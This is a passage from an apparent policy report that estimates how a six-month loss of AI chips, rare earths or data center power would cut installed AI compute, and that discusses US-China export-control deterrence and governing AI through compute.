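One way to compare the three inputs is to imagine that companies suddenly lose one of them for six months. The effect depends on how fast installed compute (the total computing power of all AI chips in operation) would otherwise have grown.

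Epoch AI estimates that the amount of computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at the same rate. After a complete halt lasting h years, installed compute as a share of its trend is:

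share of trend = 2.5^(−h)

For a six-month halt, this gives 63 percent of trend, because installed compute would stay flat instead of growing by 58 percent. The shortfall is larger when the trend is faster. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gave an earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, and at that rate a six-month halt would leave installed compute at 55 percent of trend.

The calculations below all use 2.5-fold growth and make these assumptions:

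- **Timing:** The six months start when data centers first feel the effect. TSMC finishes a logic wafer about 10 weeks before the sale of the accelerator, and installation can take another three months, so a stoppage at the fabs might take five months to reach data centers.
- **Old chips:** None wear out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also ignores retirements, because recent chips dominate the total. With 2.5-fold growth, those from the last two years provide 84 percent of it.
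- **Other inputs:** Everything except the lost input arrives on schedule.

| What is lost for six months | Assumption | Installed compute as a share of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chips | No spare chips in storage | 63% |
| Leading-edge chips | Spare chips cover the first two months | 74% |
| Chinese rare earths | Stocks last, but chip output stops growing | 92% |
| Chinese rare earths | As above, and failed motors cut output by 3% | 91% |
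| Chinese rare earths | Stocks last three months, then all fabs stop | 78% |
| New data center power | All new chips go into storage | 63% |
| New data center power | Half of the new chips replace old ones | 75% |
| New data center power | All of the new chips replace old ones | 87% |
| New data center power, in the United States only | All new American chips go into storage | 74% |

The loss of leading-edge chips is the easiest case to calculate, because only stockpiles can soften it. Installed compute could also fall below 63 percent of trend. If fabs needed another three months to restart, the halt would last nine months and installed compute would fall to 50 percent of trend. If 5 percent of existing accelerators failed during a six-month halt, it would fall to 60 percent.

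Owners would probably keep old accelerators running during a shortage, because the shortage would make them more valuable. Nick Robbins of the cloud company CoreWeave, quoted in The Information, says Nvidia's old V100 and A100 chips still earn strong returns well beyond their expected lifespan. CoreWeave rents out GPUs, so it has an interest in saying this.

The effect of a rare earth cutoff depends almost entirely on stocks. If suppliers had none, every fab might stop, and the result would be the same 63 percent as for chips. The yttrium shortage in Japan suggests that this is unlikely, since no chipmaker had reported losing production after most of a year. This is good evidence that chipmakers can survive a short cutoff, but it covers only a few elements and one country, and buyers could still find some yttrium elsewhere.

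The 92 percent figure assumes that new machines account for all growth in chip output and that a lack of magnets delays every one of them. That is pessimistic, since better chip designs also add computing power. But the shortfall would keep growing after the six months, because the missing machines would have kept producing chips. If output then started growing again from where it had stopped, installed compute would be 75 percent of trend a year later.

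By comparison, if fabs closed for six months and then returned to full production, installed compute would be 85 percent of trend a year later. A long delay to new machines can therefore do more damage than a temporary closure, even though it seems mild at first. But machine makers would probably catch up quickly, since they could build everything except the missing parts during the cutoff.

Without new power, companies can still install new accelerators by removing old ones. New chips worth 58 percent of the original total would arrive during the six months. If each did 2.7 times as much work per watt as the three-year-old chip it replaced, companies could fit them all in by removing old chips worth 21 percent of the total:

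(100 + 58 − 21) ÷ 158 = about 87 percent of trend

Many old buildings lack the cooling that new racks need, so 87 percent is optimistic. But companies could install stored chips as soon as power became available. Lost production at a fab would be much harder to make up, because the fab would need spare capacity.

The most advanced developers would lose less than these figures suggest, because they could outbid other users. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 percent of the world's compute and wanted to double their compute during the halt, they would need 40 percent of the total. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users toward smaller, cheaper ones. Those users might not notice much, because small models are improving quickly.

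### Whether chip and mineral controls deter each other

If the United States can withhold chips and China can withhold rare earths, each government may hesitate to tighten its controls for fear of the other's response. The events of late 2025 fit this idea. On September 29 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on its restricted lists. China announced its broad rare earth controls 10 days later. In November each government suspended its measure.

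Later events fit it less well. The American restrictions on chipmaking tools and HBM remained in force throughout the truce. In November 2026, ten days after China extended its suspension, the new American license rule for renting compute to Chinese companies took effect. The threat of mineral controls did not prevent that rule. It may have prevented harsher measures, but we can't tell from the record, because outsiders rarely know which measures a government considered and rejected.

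American controls directly target China's AI industry. A Chinese rare earth cutoff would probably have little effect on AI in its first six months, but it could stop car factories and delay military equipment. China can therefore use rare earths to influence American chip policy even if it can't use them to stop American companies from getting chips.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions how much bargaining power chips give the United States, arguing that they are not a permanent chokepoint because developers adapt their algorithms, enforcement has gaps, and the grey market is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. It recommends combining export controls with other measures, such as limits on large training runs and on access to inference. Beijing's refusal to allow large-scale imports of H200s supports this criticism, since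 an offer of chips has little value if the other government does not want them.

China's leverage could fade too, as plants elsewhere begin to separate heavy rare earths. A government that expects its leverage to shrink has a reason to use it sooner, so mutual deterrence may be least stable just before one side finds a substitute.

### Chips as a way to govern AI

Some researchers think the concentration of chip production could help governments make AI safer. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, identify four useful properties of compute:

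- **Detectable:** Large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in data centers that use a lot of power.
- **Excludable:** A government can keep physical chips from someone far more easily than it can restrict data, algorithms or a trained model.
- **Countable:** Officials can measure, report and verify computing power.
- **Concentrated:** A small number of companies dominate key steps in making AI chips.

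These properties could help governments monitor AI development, influence who can carry it out and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues describe options such as an international register of AI chips, mandatory reports of large training runs, and hardware that lets several parties jointly approve a risky run. They disagree about which, if any, would be desirable.

Rare earths would be a poor tool for this purpose. AI uses a tiny share of them, and the same neodymium could go into car motors or factory robots, so a government could not restrict AI's supply without tracking individual parts. Data centers are easy to detect and measure, but a government can regulate only those on its own territory. Chips come closest to having all four properties.

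The evidence from 2026 supports some of the properties more strongly than others. Epoch AI reported in September that its database of large sites, built mostly from satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute. A government could learn more by requiring companies to report. Counting compute is inexact, however. Most of Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales span a factor of about two, and a chip's real performance can differ from its specifications.

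Exclusion has proved the hardest because Chinese companies have used many restricted chips by smuggling them in or renting them abroad. A government may also decide to allow sales. *The economics of compute export controls* describes the American policy of January 2026, which capped sales of chips such as the H200 to China at half the equivalent American volume. The White House also proposed a 25 percent surcharge. The Council on Foreign Relations called the policy "strategically incoherent and unenforceable."

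Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the most widely discussed threat to governing AI through compute. It adds that developers can gain capability through longer inference, distillation or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), which typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for the initial training. A rule that covers only large training runs would miss all three.

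*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) replies that better algorithms usually also help the companies with the most chips, so the most capable models will still need large data centers. It adds that training a leading model on many home computers will probably never be possible.

This is a good reply if the aim is to oversee the most advanced models, but it is weaker if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that requires 100,000 chips today will require about 4,400 of the same chips in three years. Chip controls could still delay the spread of that ability, giving governments time to prepare other defenses.

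Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that some specialized models may be dangerous despite needing little compute. They also warn that monitoring chips could expose private data and trade secrets, and that controlling who gets compute could concentrate power in a few hands. They recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls and using controls on compute only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.
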